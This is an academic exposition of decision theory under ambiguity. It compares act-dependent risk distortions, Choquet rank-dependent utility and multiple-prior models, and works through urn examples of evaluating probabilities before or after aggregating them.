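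This affects what φ measures. The CAC40 participant gives a simple even chance a weight of 0.41 and an index event of the same subjective probability a weight of 0.34. Suppose the same person gave a complex even chance a weight of 0.36. Most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.34 would then appear even when the odds are known, so it would be doubtful to attribute all of it to ambiguity. Source theory could treat complex risks as a separate source with its own function, but that function would differ from g, so the person would count as non-neutral to ambiguity for events whose probabilities they had been told.

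Baillon and colleagues knew of these findings but kept a single g for parsimony. They hold that it is approximately right for risks that do not arouse particular emotions, and they list complex arithmetic among the exceptions. That description seems too narrow, because people can find odds hard to work out without feeling anything about them, and judging a stock index is at least as hard.

Compound risks raise the same difficulty. In a compound risk, one random draw determines the odds of another. For example, a coin flip might determine whether a person draws from an urn with two winning balls in ten or one with eight in ten, so that the overall chance of winning is one half. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found that people value such gambles differently from simple ones with the same overall chance, and are more averse to them when that chance is higher. The participant above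 shows a similar pattern in bets on the CAC40, even though the odds of a compound risk are fully specified and those of the CAC40 bets are not.

Still, disliking complicated odds differs from disliking unknown ones. In an earlier version of that study, *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, a majority of ambiguity-neutral people valued compound risks differently from their simple equivalents. Almost a quarter of the people who valued the two alike were not neutral to ambiguity. All of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample, so trouble with multiplying probabilities is unlikely to explain their attitude to ambiguity.

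An experimenter can still define φ against a single simple device, such as one draw from a known urn, because the theory allows any uniform source as the standard. φ would then describe how the person treats the index compared with that device. To separate the effect of unknown odds from the effect of complexity, the experimenter would also need to compare the index with a gamble that has known odds and is equally hard to evaluate.

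## A different distortion for each act

No probability measure and single distortion function can reproduce Ann's choices in the three-colour urn, where she squares probabilities and prefers the bets with known odds. One response is to let the distortion change with the act. Van Oosten and Wang prove, as their Theorem 6, that Choquet rank-dependent preferences can usually be rewritten in this way. Instead of one risk distortion g and a non-additive capacity ν, the person then has an ordinary probability measure Q and a distortion function g_X for each act X:

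V(X) = ∫u(X) d(g_X∘Q).

Every act keeps the value it had under the original formula. Ambiguity moves out of the capacity and into the distortion.

The measure Q is a reference probability, a best estimate that covers all events but that the person does not fully trust. It must match the stated odds wherever they exist. An analyst might start from a lottery machine with known odds, estimate probabilities for everything else, and combine them by assuming that the machine is independent of everything else. Or the analyst might first estimate a model of everything and then decide which parts to trust fully.

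Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, describe a portfolio manager who has enough data to be sure of the distribution of losses on a property insurance portfolio, but not on a stock with a short history. Even if both losses have the same distribution under the model, it would be unreasonable to insist that they are equally risky.

### From event weights to distortions

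Take an act X and a payoff level x. The event that X pays more than x has a reference probability Q(X > x) and an event weight g(ν(X > x)). Let g_X be the function that turns the first number into the second:

g_X(Q(X > x)) = g(ν(X > x)).

As x falls from the act's best payoff to below its worst, the event that X pays more than x grows from impossible to certain. Both numbers rise from 0 to 1, so g_X is increasing and maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. The Choquet integral uses only the weights of events of this kind, so the act's value stays the same. Utility doesn't change these events, because u is strictly increasing and X therefore pays more than x exactly when its utility exceeds u(x).

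In Ann's urn, where only the number of red balls is known, a natural Q gives each colour ⅓. Her risk distortion is g(p) = p², and her matching probabilities are ⅓ for red, ¼ each for blue and yellow, ⅔ for "blue or yellow", and 7/12 each for "red or blue" and "red or yellow". Suppose an act X pays 5 million dollars on blue, 1 million on yellow and nothing on red. It pays more than 1 million only on blue, so g_X(⅓) = g(¼) = 1/16. It pays more than nothing on blue or yellow, so g_X(⅔) = g(⅔) = 4/9.

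The table compares this act with others that give the same three prizes in a different order. Ann's utilities for the prizes are 1.5, 1 and 0.

| Colours, from best prize to worst | g_X(⅓) | g_X(⅔) | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: a lottery with known odds of ⅓ for each prize | 1/9 | 4/9 | 0.500 |
| Blue, yellow, red | 1/16 | 4/9 | 0.476 |
| Red, blue, yellow | 1/9 | 49/144 | 0.396 |
| Blue, red, yellow | 1/16 | 49/144 | 0.372 |

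Swapping blue and yellow makes no difference to Ann, since she treats them alike. Under Q, all four acts give a one-in-three chance of each prize, so anyone who judged acts only by their distributions under Q would be indifferent among them. Ann isn't, because the chances she is unsure of differ from act to act. When red pays nothing, she knows that she has a two-in-three chance of winning something, and only the chance of the top prize is uncertain. When red pays the top prize, she knows the chance of the top prize but not the chance of winning something. When red pays the middle prize, she knows neither chance, and she values that act least.

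Theorem 6 also assumes there are known events of every probability. The urn alone doesn't provide them, but adding an independent lottery machine does, without affecting these acts.

### When the reference probability is zero

The definition of g_X fails if one reference probability leads to two different weights. Suppose Q assigns probability 0 to drawing a green ball, but Ann suspects the urn may contain a few. Her matching probability is 0.25 for blue and 0.3 for "blue or green". An act pays 5 million on blue, 3 million on green, 1 million on yellow and nothing on red. The event that it pays more than 3 million is blue, and the event that it pays more than 1 million is "blue or green". Both events have a reference probability of ⅓, but their weights are 0.0625 and 0.09, so g_X is not well defined at ⅓.

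Van Oosten and Wang exclude such cases with null set consistency, which requires a person to be indifferent between any two acts that differ only on an event with reference probability 0. For Choquet rank-dependent preferences, this is equivalent to ν giving the same value to any two events that differ only by such an event. If the nested events for two payoff levels of an act have the same reference probability, they differ only by an event of probability 0, so their weights are equal. The proof also uses the condition to show that g_X has no jumps along the probabilities that the act generates. Shen and colleagues build the condition into their framework by treating acts that differ only on a zero-probability event as the same act.

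Null set consistency lets a person doubt the probabilities Q assigns to outcomes, but not suspect that an outcome with zero probability under Q could occur. This is restrictive because an investor may worry most about losses that the statistical model rules out. The simplest remedy is to choose a Q that gives the doubtful event a small positive probability. If green had a reference probability of 0.001, g_X would have to rise from 0.0625 to 0.09 over a very short interval, which is possible.

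### What restrains the family

The functions g_X must satisfy two constraints. If an act depends only on events with known probabilities, g_X must equal g at every probability the act generates. Functions for comonotonic acts must also agree at any probability that both acts generate. To see why, suppose X and Y are comonotonic and the events "X > x" and "Y > y" have the same reference probability. Comonotonic acts never rank two states in opposite order, so one of these events contains the other. Because their probabilities are equal, the events differ only by an event of probability 0, and by null set consistency they have the same weight.

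The size of the prizes doesn't affect the distortion. An act that pays 90, 20 and 10 dollars on blue, yellow and red has the same distortion function as one that pays 5 million, 1 million and nothing on the same colors. A bet on blue pays the same on red and yellow, so it is comonotonic both with acts that rank the colors blue, yellow, red and with acts that rank them blue, red, yellow. The functions for both rankings must therefore equal 1/16 at ⅓, as the bet's does, although they differ at ⅔.

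The same reasoning applies to every act, because X is always comonotonic with a bet on the event "X > x". Each value of g_X is the weight of some bet, so a full list of event weights determines the whole family of distortions. It would be more accurate to speak of a distortion for each ordering of the states than for each act.

Van Oosten and Wang's Theorem 8 gives the converse. Besides the two restrictions already described, it requires that g_X be continuous along the probabilities that X generates, and that enlarging the winning event of a bet never lower the bet's function. Any preference with a family of functions that meets these requirements is a Choquet rank-dependent preference that satisfies null set consistency. The proof recovers the weight of an event A by applying the function for a bet on A to Q(A). Null set consistency follows from the agreement between comonotonic acts, so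 it needs no separate assumption. If A and B differ only by an event of probability 0, a bet on A and a bet on B are each comonotonic with a bet on their overlap, which has the same reference probability, so all three events have the same weight.

g_X is unique only at the probabilities that the act generates. For the acts in the table these are ⅓ and ⅔, besides 0 and 1, and any increasing function through the right points would do equally well. It makes no sense to ask what weight Ann gives a probability of ½ when she evaluates one of them. An act whose payoff varies continuously, such as an investment in a stock index, can determine the entire curve.

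Without the restraints, the formula could fit almost any behaviour. Suppose utility is linear and g_X equals a constant c at every probability strictly between 0 and 1. An act that pays 60, 40 and 0 dollars on the three colours is then worth 60c dollars, which can be anything from 0 to 60. With c = 0.2, it is worth 12 dollars. Another act, with c = 0.8, pays 50, 30 and 0 dollars on the same colours and is worth 40 dollars, although it pays less than the first act on two colours and the same on the third. The two acts are comonotonic, so the restraints would give them the same weights and the first act would be worth more.

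Fitting a separate curve to each act would therefore be a poor way to build a model. The family of curves contains no more information than g, ν and Q together, and it is much harder to specify directly. A few matching probabilities and one risk distortion are enough to describe Ann's attitudes to the urn, whereas the corresponding curves have to satisfy consistency conditions across every pair of comonotonic acts. Van Oosten and Wang offer the formula mainly as a way of looking at these preferences. It suits someone who already has a statistical model and wants to see where ambiguity makes a person depart from it.

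### Reading ambiguity attitude from the gap

The difference between g_X and g reflects how the person perceives and treats the ambiguity in X. Van Oosten and Wang illustrate the most natural case with a choice between an established share and a recently launched cryptocurrency. The two assets' weekly losses have the same distribution under Q, but the investor trusts that estimate only for the share, and so prefers the share. A person has reference ambiguity aversion if they always consider an act with known odds at least as good as any other act with the same distribution under Q.

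In terms of distortions, reference ambiguity aversion means that g_X never exceeds g at the probabilities that X generates. This is equivalent to ν(A) ≤ Q(A) for every event A, which puts Q in the core of ν. The two conditions are equivalent because g_X(Q(A)) = g(ν(A)) whenever A is the event that X pays more than some level, and because g is strictly increasing, g(ν(A)) ≤ g(Q(A)) exactly when ν(A) ≤ Q(A). Ann meets the condition because every entry in the table is at or below the 1/9 and 4/9 that she applies to known odds, so her ambiguity aversion looks like additional pessimism about Q.

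Ordinary ambiguity aversion is weaker, since it requires only that the core contain some probability measure, not necessarily Q. The gap therefore need not reflect an attitude to ambiguity. Suppose Carl also squares probabilities but considers blue more likely than yellow. His matching probabilities are ⅓ for red, 0.4 for blue and about 0.267 for yellow. They add up like ordinary probabilities, so he is neutral to ambiguity. Yet if Q gives each colour ⅓, his function for a bet on blue is 0.16 at ⅓, above g(⅓) = 0.111, and his function for a bet on yellow is 0.071, below it.

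Carl's distortions vary from act to act only because he disagrees with Q. If his own probabilities were the reference, all the gaps would disappear. The gap between g_X and g therefore measures attitude to ambiguity only for someone who accepts Q as a best estimate. When an analyst has supplied Q, the analyst needs to check that the person accepts it. Van Oosten and Wang's test of neutrality is whether ν is additive. It doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use Q.

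### Ambiguity first, then risk

The functions g_X also combine the two attitudes that the model was supposed to separate. We can undo this by writing g_X = g∘h_X, where h_X turns a reference probability into a matching probability:

h_X(Q(X > x)) = ν(X > x).

The person first uses h_X to give the act a probability distribution and then evaluates that distribution like a lottery with known odds. Van Oosten and Wang (2025) develop this two-step procedure into a general model in *Aggregate then evaluate*, although they construct the distribution directly from ν, without a reference probability.

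For the act that pays 5 million on blue, 1 million on yellow and nothing on red, Ann's chance of the top prize is ¼. Her chance of winning something is ⅔, which leaves ⅔ − ¼ = 5/12 for the middle prize and ⅓ for nothing. If blue and yellow swap prizes, yellow gets ¼ and blue gets 5/12. In all six orderings of the colours, red keeps ⅓, the better-paid of blue and yellow gets ¼, and the other gets 5/12. Ann's ambiguity aversion consists of moving a chance of 1/12 from the better-paid of the two uncertain colours to the other. The squaring comes afterwards and is the same for every act.

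The second step can also use other attitudes to risk. In an example from *Aggregate then evaluate*, one act pays 6 dollars on blue, another 5 on yellow, another 4 on red, and the last pays 1 whatever happens. The person gives blue a chance of 0.25, yellow 0.28 and red 1/3. By expected payoff, the acts are worth 1.50, 1.40, 1.33 and 1 dollars. If utility is the square root of money, their expected utilities are about 0.61, 0.63, 0.67 and 1, so the ranking reverses even though the treatment of ambiguity stays the same.

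The first step must satisfy three conditions. A better act never gets a worse distribution. Acts that converge state by state get distributions that converge. Converting payoffs into utilities before constructing the distribution gives the same result as converting them afterwards. Van Oosten and Wang prove that these conditions hold exactly when the distribution comes from a continuous capacity ν, with the chance of more than x equal to ν(X > x). The third condition works much like the agreement between comonotonic acts, since it prevents a person from reducing the chance of blue by more when the prize on blue is larger.

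### A capacity for each level of utility

Some people may do exactly that, or may worry less about ambiguity when they are better off. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, cites experiments in which ambiguity aversion varied with circumstances of this kind, and proposes a model in which the capacity depends on the overall value of the act. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, there is a capacity ν_v for each level v in between. The value of an act is the v that solves

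∫u(X) dν_v = v.

The definition is circular because the capacity and the value determine each other, so the model requires the equation to have exactly one solution for each act. This holds, for example, if event weights change more slowly than v and no uncertain event has a weight of 0 or 1 at either end of the scale.

Suppose an urn holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion, and each colour has a weight of 0.3 + 0.2v, where v is the value of the act. An act that gives a utility of 0.5 on black and 0 on red has the value v = 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2v), so v is about 0.167 and the weight of black is ⅓. Adding 0.5 to the utility of both outcomes changes the equation to v = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2v), which gives v ≈ 0.722 and a weight of 4/9. The value has therefore risen by about 0.556, more than the 0.5 added. Ozbek proves that adding the same utility everywhere always raises the value by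 that amount if and only if the capacity is the same at every level.

Van Oosten and Wang's restraints rule this out. The two acts rank black and red in the same order, so black must have the same weight in both. Ozbek's model is less restrictive. It requires only that acts a person finds equally good share a capacity, while Van Oosten and Wang's restraints require the same event weights for every act.

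Ozbek's model also makes testable predictions. If two comonotonic acts are equally good, any mixture of them must be as good as each. At a given level v, an experimenter can find a gain a on black and a loss b on red that together leave the person as well off as before. The weight of black at that level is then b/(a + b). For the person in the example, at v = 0.5, a gain of 0.3 on black offsets a loss of 0.2 on red, so the weight is 0.4. The same capacity must then predict that person's choices about other acts at that level.

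As Ozbek acknowledges, such measurements do not separate perceived ambiguity from attitude toward it. When the weight of black rises from ⅓ to 4/9, the person may be considering a narrower range of probabilities for black, or giving more weight to the best case in an unchanged range. Both explanations fit the same choices, as did the two accounts of Ann's matching probabilities. The separation from risk attitude depends on Ozbek's assumption that people value lotteries with known odds by expected utility, so the model does not cover anyone who makes the Allais choices.

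*Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) describes a similar dependence in a model that assigns a penalty to each candidate probability measure. If ambiguity aversion declines as people become better off, the set of penalty functions depends on the act and grows as the act's utility rises.

### Distortions that vary for other reasons

In finance and insurance, distortions often vary with information. *On conditional distortion risk measures under uncertainty* (2022) uses a family of distortion functions, one for each state of the environment. Aldalbahi and Grigorova (2025), in *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity*, apply such functions to a capacity instead of a probability. An insurer might, for example, distort the chance of a large claim more strongly after a storm warning. Given the same information, every act gets the same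 distortion, so these models describe how attitudes respond to news. They are closer to Choquet rank-dependent utility with a g that can change than to a family in which two acts have different distortions at the same time. In the robust distortion risk measures of *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (2024), however, the person considers a set of distortions, and the one that determines an act's value can differ from act to act.

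Other models explain why the treatment of ambiguity should depend on the act. Ozbek describes a 2026 model by Payró, Takeoka and Xia in which a person chooses a capacity for each act, weighing the value it gives the act against the mental effort it requires. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), the person chooses how precisely to think about the probabilities. In one example, blue and green balls each have a probability somewhere between 0 and ½, and the person can narrow either range towards ¼ by making an effort. Someone betting on blue alone only has to think about blue, but an act that depends on both colours requires effort on both, so people in this model dislike acts that depend on many ambiguous events.

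In this model, a change in perception explains why people treat two acts differently, but only because the model assumes that change. Someone whose perception stays fixed while their attitude changes could also make choices that fit the model. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need evidence about the effort, such as how long people deliberate or what they would pay for information about each colour.

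## Risk distortion in models with several candidate probabilities

Ann's two-step procedure gives each act a single probability distribution and then applies her risk attitude. Most models of ambiguity instead value the act under each of several candidate probabilities and then combine the values. Maxmin expected utility, for example, values an act under every candidate and keeps the lowest value. In *Aggregate then evaluate*, Van Oosten and Wang call this order evaluate-then-aggregate, and their title names Ann's order.

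With several candidate probabilities, a model can apply the risk distortion g before or after combining them, and this order can change which act a person prefers. The order makes no difference for someone who trusts a single probability.

### Two orders for one urn

Van Oosten and Wang compare the two orders on the four acts described earlier, which pay 6 dollars on blue, 5 on yellow, 4 on red or 1 dollar for sure. Since 60 of the urn's 90 balls are blue or yellow, there are 61 possible compositions, from no blue balls to 60.

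Someone who evaluates first values the blue act under each composition. If this person is risk-neutral and x balls are blue, the act is worth 6x/90 dollars, which ranges from 0 to 4. The yellow act's value ranges from 0 to 3.33 dollars. The person then combines each act's 61 values, for instance by taking the lowest or a weighted average.

Someone who aggregates the candidate probabilities first needs only one chance for blue and one for yellow, here 0.25 and 0.28. These sum to 0.53, less than the known ⅔ chance of blue or yellow, and the shortfall reflects a dislike of ambiguity. With both chances fixed, the blue act ranks first by expected payoff and last by square-root utility, as shown earlier, so only the attitude to risk changes the ranking.

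Van Oosten and Wang find the second order simpler and more natural in this example, but they don't claim that it describes people better. The number of valuations, 61, is a weak argument for that order, because someone who goes by the lowest value only has to look at the least favourable composition.

The order matters mainly because it can change what people choose. Suppose a person squares probabilities, gives the prize a utility of 1, and weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8. The chance of blue lies between 0 and 2/3. Aggregating first gives 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4, which the person squares to get 1/16. Evaluating first gives values of 0 and 4/9, whose weighted average is 3/8 × 4/9 = 1/6. A bet on red has a known chance of 1/3 and is worth 1/9 under either order. So the person bets on red if they aggregate first and on blue if they evaluate first.

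Squaring makes a ⅔ chance four times as valuable as a ⅓ chance, so someone who evaluates first can benefit from a wide spread of possible chances. For that person, the matching probability of blue is √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, compared with 0.25 for someone who aggregates first or who evaluates first without distorting probabilities. Matching therefore no longer removes the effect of g, and a difference in risk attitude can look like a difference in ambiguity attitude.

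This problem does not arise for single bets if the person considers only the worst case. The lowest of several squared probabilities is the square of the lowest probability, and the same holds for any increasing g.

### Distorting the odds within each state

Two theories that evaluate first use Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which each state of the world leads to a lottery with known odds. Write R(f) for the rank-dependent utility of the lottery that act f gives in a state, computed with a utility function u and a risk distortion g. In the model of Wang (2022), in *Rank-Dependent Utility Under Multiple Priors*, who is not Van Oosten's co-author, the value of the act is

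V(f) = min over μ in C of E_μ[R(f)],

where C is the set of candidate probabilities over states. This is maxmin expected utility with rank-dependent utility in place of expected utility for the lotteries.

The axioms follow the same division. Laeven and Stadje (2023) explain in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that Wang keeps the usual maxmin axioms for acts but replaces ordinary mixtures of lotteries with subjective mixtures of probabilities. A further axiom for lotteries, p-trade-off consistency, requires that trade-offs between the probabilities of certain ranked outcomes not depend on the other outcomes. Wang adds that the model is compatible with a set of choices Mark Machina devised, which challenge Choquet expected utility much as Ellsberg's choices challenge Savage's theory.

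Laeven and Stadje's own theory, which they last revised in March 2026, lets some candidates be more plausible than others:

V(f) = min over μ of {E_μ[R(f)] + c(μ)}.

The penalty c(μ) is never negative and is 0 for at least one measure, which one can think of as the person's best estimate. If it is 0 for every measure in C and infinite for all others, the model reduces to Wang's formula. If it is a multiple of relative entropy, the model is a version of multiplier preferences that allows for the Allais choices. The penalty can also be recovered from behaviour, since the smallest c(μ) that fits is the largest amount by which the person's value for any act without lotteries exceeds that act's expected utility under μ.

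Two of the axioms carry most of the weight:

- Dual ambiguity aversion: if two acts depend only on the state and are equally good, any mixture of their utilities is at least as good as either.
- Weak certainty dual independence: if one act is at least as good as another, it remains so when the person adds the same lottery with known odds to both, provided that the lottery is comonotonic with each act within every state. "Adding" here means adding utilities.

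The second axiom covers only additions with known odds, and Laeven and Stadje use four urns to explain why. Urns A, B, C and D hold 25 balls each. A and B together contain 25 red and 25 black balls, while C and D together contain 30 red and 20 black. A random number from 1 to 25 decides the bets. A bet on an urn pays 100 dollars if the number is no larger than the urn's count of red balls.

Most people would rather bet on C than on A. For a risk-neutral person who judges bets by their worst case, a bet on C is worth 20 dollars, because C must hold at least 5 red balls, and a bet on A is worth nothing. Adding a bet on B to each reverses the preference. Every red ball missing from A is in B, so the bets on A and B together have an expected payoff of exactly 100 dollars, while the bets on C and B together could be worth as little as 20. The bets on A and B hedge the uncertainty about the composition,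 even though within any given composition they move together and don't hedge each other.

If mixing with a comonotonic lottery also leaves preferences unchanged, the penalty reduces to a set of equally plausible candidates. This stronger axiom is less convincing when the lottery makes up most of the mixture. Someone who chose an act mainly because it was less ambiguous may no longer care about ambiguity when almost all the payoff has known odds.

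Neither theory requires g to be pessimistic, whereas a model by Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva uses a set of convex distortions. Laeven and Stadje also apply their theory to financial regulation. With linear utility and g(p) = max(p − 0.95, 0)/0.05, R is the average payoff in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which banks call expected shortfall. The formula then lets a bank allow for doubts about its loss model when it measures expected shortfall, which no theory built on expected utility for known odds can do.

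However, both theories apply g only to the lottery within a state and leave the probabilities of the states undistorted. Suppose the earlier doubter has linear utility, a reference probability of ½ for a rise in a stock index, and an entropy penalty with θ = 50. A 100-dollar bet on the rise is then worth 28.31 dollars. If this person also squares known probabilities, a coin toss for 100 dollars is worth 25 dollars, but the bet on the index is still worth 28.31 dollars, because its payoff in each state is certain and g does not change a certain payoff. A bet against the rise is worth the same, so the person prefers either bet on the index to the coin toss.

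This person seeks ambiguity by the test of matching probabilities, because the matching probabilities of the rise and its complement are each √0.2831 ≈ 0.53 and sum to more than 1. Yet Laeven and Stadje prove that everyone who satisfies their axioms is ambiguity averse. The results differ because Laeven and Stadje define neutrality as taking a plain expectation over states, however the person treats known probabilities. A person who is neutral in this sense and squares known probabilities would pay 50 dollars for the index bet and 25 for the coin.

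With an urn, an analyst can avoid this by treating the composition as the state and the draw as the lottery, so that g applies to the draw, but a stock index can't be divided into a state and a lottery in this way.

### A separate utility for ambiguity

Another way to evaluate first is to combine the values with a capacity. Abdellaoui and Zank (2022), in *Source and rank-dependent utility*, also let each state lead to a lottery, and order the events E₁, …, Eₙ from the one with the best lottery to the one with the worst. The value of the act is

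V(f) = π₁φ(R(f₁)) + … + πₙφ(R(fₙ)),

where fᵢ is the lottery on Eᵢ, φ is an increasing function, and the πᵢ are rank-dependent decision weights from a capacity W over states. A dislike of ambiguity can enter through W, through a concave φ, or through both. Several familiar models are special cases.

| Risk distortion g | Capacity W | Function φ | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Additive | Linear | Subjective expected utility |
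| Identity | Any | Linear | Choquet expected utility |
| Identity | Additive | Any | Recursive expected utility |
| Any | Any | Linear | Rank-dependent utility for lotteries and for events |
| Any | Any | Any | Full model |

The main axiom concerns replacing one outcome with another. Suppose a person is indifferent between two acts, one paying 25 dollars on some branch and the other paying 4 dollars there, and remains indifferent when the 25 becomes 64 and the 4 becomes 25. The step from 4 to 25 dollars is then worth as much as the step from 25 to 64, as it would be with square-root utility. The axiom requires this equivalence to hold wherever one measures it, as long as the replacements do not change the ranking of the outcomes.

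The equivalences reveal u when measured on the branches of lotteries, and the combination of φ and u when measured on events that pay fixed amounts. If the axiom requires only that each kind of measurement be consistent with itself, the full model follows. If it also requires the two kinds to agree with each other, φ must be linear. Without the restriction on rankings, the axiom reduces the model to subjective expected utility.

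In this model W reflects both risk attitude and ambiguity attitude, whereas Abdellaoui and Zank use it to represent ambiguity attitude. Let φ be linear and u(0) = 0. A bet that pays x if E occurs is worth W(E)u(x), and a known chance p of x is worth g(p)u(x). The two are equal when g(p) = W(E), so the matching probability is g⁻¹(W(E)). W is therefore the event weight of Choquet rank-dependent utility, which combines the two attitudes. Abdellaoui and Zank raise a similar point about people whose event weights are distorted subjective probabilities, where the question is whether this distortion is the same as g. When φ is curved, the matching probability can also vary with the prize, as in Strzalecki's version of multiplier preferences.

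### One distribution for each act

Aggregating first doesn't require rank-dependent utility. In the Choquet version, the chance that act X pays more than x is ν(X > x), and the person can value the resulting distribution by any continuous rule that ranks better distributions higher. If that rule is rank-dependent utility, the model is Choquet rank-dependent utility. Another such rule averages the sure amounts that several people with different exponential utilities would accept in place of the distribution.

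Van Oosten and Wang derive this general model from the four regularity axioms behind matching probabilities and a fifth, cumulative dominance, which comes from work by Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker. Cumulative dominance requires a person to be indifferent between X and Y if, for every payoff level x, they find a bet on "X pays more than x" exactly as good as a bet on "Y pays more than x". The derivation does not need coin-flip midpoints or comonotonic mixtures, because the model does not restrict the form of the person's risk attitude.

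The Choquet version excludes some ways of aggregating. If the median payoff of an investment is 40 dollars under one model and 60 under another, a person could average the two to get 50, and do the same for every other percentile. This rule treats amounts of money differently from their utilities, so it violates one of the conditions that characterise the Choquet version.

Epstein and Zhang's four-colour urn illustrates what cumulative dominance can ignore. The urn holds 100 balls, of which 50 are red or black and 50 are green or black. If x balls are black, x are white, 50 − x are red and 50 − x are green. An act pays 100 dollars on black, 50 on red or green, and nothing on white.

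A risk-neutral person who considers every composition and aggregates first gives each event its lowest chance, which is 0 for black and ½ for "black, red or green". This person therefore treats the act as having no chance of paying 100 dollars and an even chance of paying 50, and values it at 25 dollars. A risk-neutral person who evaluates first values the act at 50 dollars, because its expected payoff is [100x + 50(100 − 2x)]/100 = 50 dollars whatever x is.

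The low figure combines two urn compositions that can't both be true, since the one with no black balls also has no white ones. Cumulative dominance still requires the person to treat the act like a coin toss for 50 dollars, because the bets at every payoff level match. People may well overlook the offset, so the axiom could still describe behaviour, but it is hard to defend as advice to someone who knows how the urn was filled.

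Evaluating first guarantees that if an act is at least as good as another under every candidate probability, it is at least as good overall. Aggregating first violates this condition here, because the act is as good as a sure 50 dollars under every composition but is worth only 25 dollars overall.

Antoine Bommier dropped a condition of this kind in *A dual approach to ambiguity aversion* (2017), eight years before Van Oosten and Wang named the two orders. Working in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, he replaced their state-by-state monotonicity with a requirement that people respect first-order stochastic dominance, which means preferring one distribution to another if it gives a higher chance of exceeding every payoff level. In his theory, a person first combines ambiguous beliefs into equivalent unambiguous ones and then uses these to value acts. Van Oosten and Wang follow the same order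 but start from Savage's acts and a family of events with agreed odds, so matching probabilities supply the single distribution.

### When the two orders agree

Ann can be described in either order. Her matching probabilities are ⅓ for red and ¼ each for blue and yellow, and the core of her ν contains every measure that gives red ⅓ and blue between ¼ and 5/12. The earlier act pays 5 million dollars on blue, 1 million on yellow and nothing on red, with utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0. If blue has probability b and she squares probabilities, the act is worth 1.5b² + (4/9 − b²) = 4/9 + 0.5b². This is lowest at b = ¼, where it is about 0.476, the same value the Choquet formula gave.

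Theorem 5 in Van Oosten and Wang's article on Choquet rank-dependent utility states when this works for every act. The equation

min over μ in the core of ν of ∫u(X) d(g∘μ) = ∫u(X) d(g∘ν)

holds for all acts X if and only if ν is supermodular. On the left, the person evaluates first, using rank-dependent utility with the same g under each candidate. Unlike in Wang's and Laeven and Stadje's formulas, g distorts the candidate probabilities themselves.

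Suppose first that ν is supermodular, and that an act pays its best outcome on E₁, its next best on E₂ and so on. The events that matter to its value are those on which it pays more than some level, namely the upper events E₁, E₁∪E₂, E₁∪E₂∪E₃ and so on.

1. Define a measure μ* that gives each Eⱼ whatever it adds to ν when it joins the better-paid events. By construction, μ* equals ν on every upper event.
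2. Supermodularity means that an event adds at least as much to ν when it joins a larger set as when it joins a smaller one. Take any event A made up of some of the Eⱼ, and build it up from the best-paid piece to the worst. Each piece adds no more to ν than μ* gives it, because the better-paid pieces of A are only some of all the better-paid events. Adding up the pieces shows that ν(A) is at most μ*(A), so μ* is in the core. The same argument works after dividing the Eⱼ more finely.
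3. Every other measure in the core gives each upper event at least as much as ν does. Since g is increasing, no such measure can give the act a lower value than μ* does. The minimum is therefore the value under μ*, which is the Choquet value.

For the converse, suppose the equation holds for all acts. Take any events C and D, and consider an act with utility 2 on C∩D, 1 on the rest of C∪D, and 0 elsewhere. Its Choquet value is g(ν(C∩D)) + g(ν(C∪D)). By assumption, some measure μ in the core gives the same total. Neither term can be lower under μ than under ν, so both must be equal, and because g is strictly increasing, μ agrees with ν on C∩D and on C∪D. Since μ is additive,

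ν(C∪D) + ν(C∩D) = μ(C) + μ(D) ≥ ν(C) + ν(D),

which is supermodularity.

The four-colour urn fails this condition. The lowest chances of "red or black" and "green or black" are ½ each, which sum to 1, but the lowest chances of their union and overlap are ½ and 0, which sum to only ½. The Choquet value of the act on that urn combines the lowest chance of black with the highest chance of white, which occur under different compositions. For a person who squares probabilities and has linear utility, this value is 50 × ¼ = 12.50 dollars, while the lowest value under any single composition is 25 dollars.

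The proof requires only that g be strictly increasing, so it covers inverse-S shapes as well as pessimistic ones. *Aggregate then evaluate* extends the result beyond rank-dependent utility. When ν is supermodular, the same candidate μ* minimizes the act's probability of exceeding each payoff level, so it is the worst candidate for anyone who prefers distributions that make higher payoffs more likely, whatever their other attitudes to risk.

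### Why the core of g∘ν is the wrong set

A second formula can give the same values and suggest a different set of candidates. If the event weight g∘ν is itself supermodular, the standard result for Choquet expected utility applies to it directly:

∫u(X) d(g∘ν) = min over μ in the core of g∘ν of ∫u(X) dμ.

This looks like ordinary maxmin expected utility without distortion. Ann meets the condition, so an analyst could describe her as an expected-utility maximiser who considers every measure in the core of g∘ν.

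That description misstates what Ann is unsure about. She knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, but her event weights are 1/9 for red and 4/9 for "blue or yellow", so the core of g∘ν contains measures that give red any probability from 1/9 to 5/9. For blue, the range is 1/16 to about 0.66, instead of 1/4 to 5/12. The core even includes measures that give a fair coin a chance of heads as low as 1/4.

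Her pessimism about known odds has widened the set. This is clearest for someone who squares probabilities but has an additive ν. This person has a single probability in mind, which is the only one in the core of ν, but the core of g∘ν contains many. Van Oosten and Wang therefore reject the core of g∘ν as the person's set of candidates. They point out that the second formula takes the minimum over expected utilities, although the person evaluates known odds by rank-dependent utility, and that g∘ν does not represent the ambiguity component of the preferences.

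Van Oosten and Wang's argument assumes that people distort candidate probabilities in the same way as known ones. In Wang's theory, and in Laeven and Stadje's when the penalty reduces to a set, people don't distort the probabilities of states, so the weight of an event that depends only on the state is its lowest candidate probability. Suppose someone with linear utility would pay 25 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on a coin toss, and the same for a bet that an index will rise or a bet that it won't. In the first two theories, this person squares the coin's probability and considers probabilities from ¼ to ¾ for a rise in the index. In Van Oosten and Wang's, the person squares every probability and has only one candidate, ½. Their explanation is simpler, and it fits the person's treating the index just like the coin.

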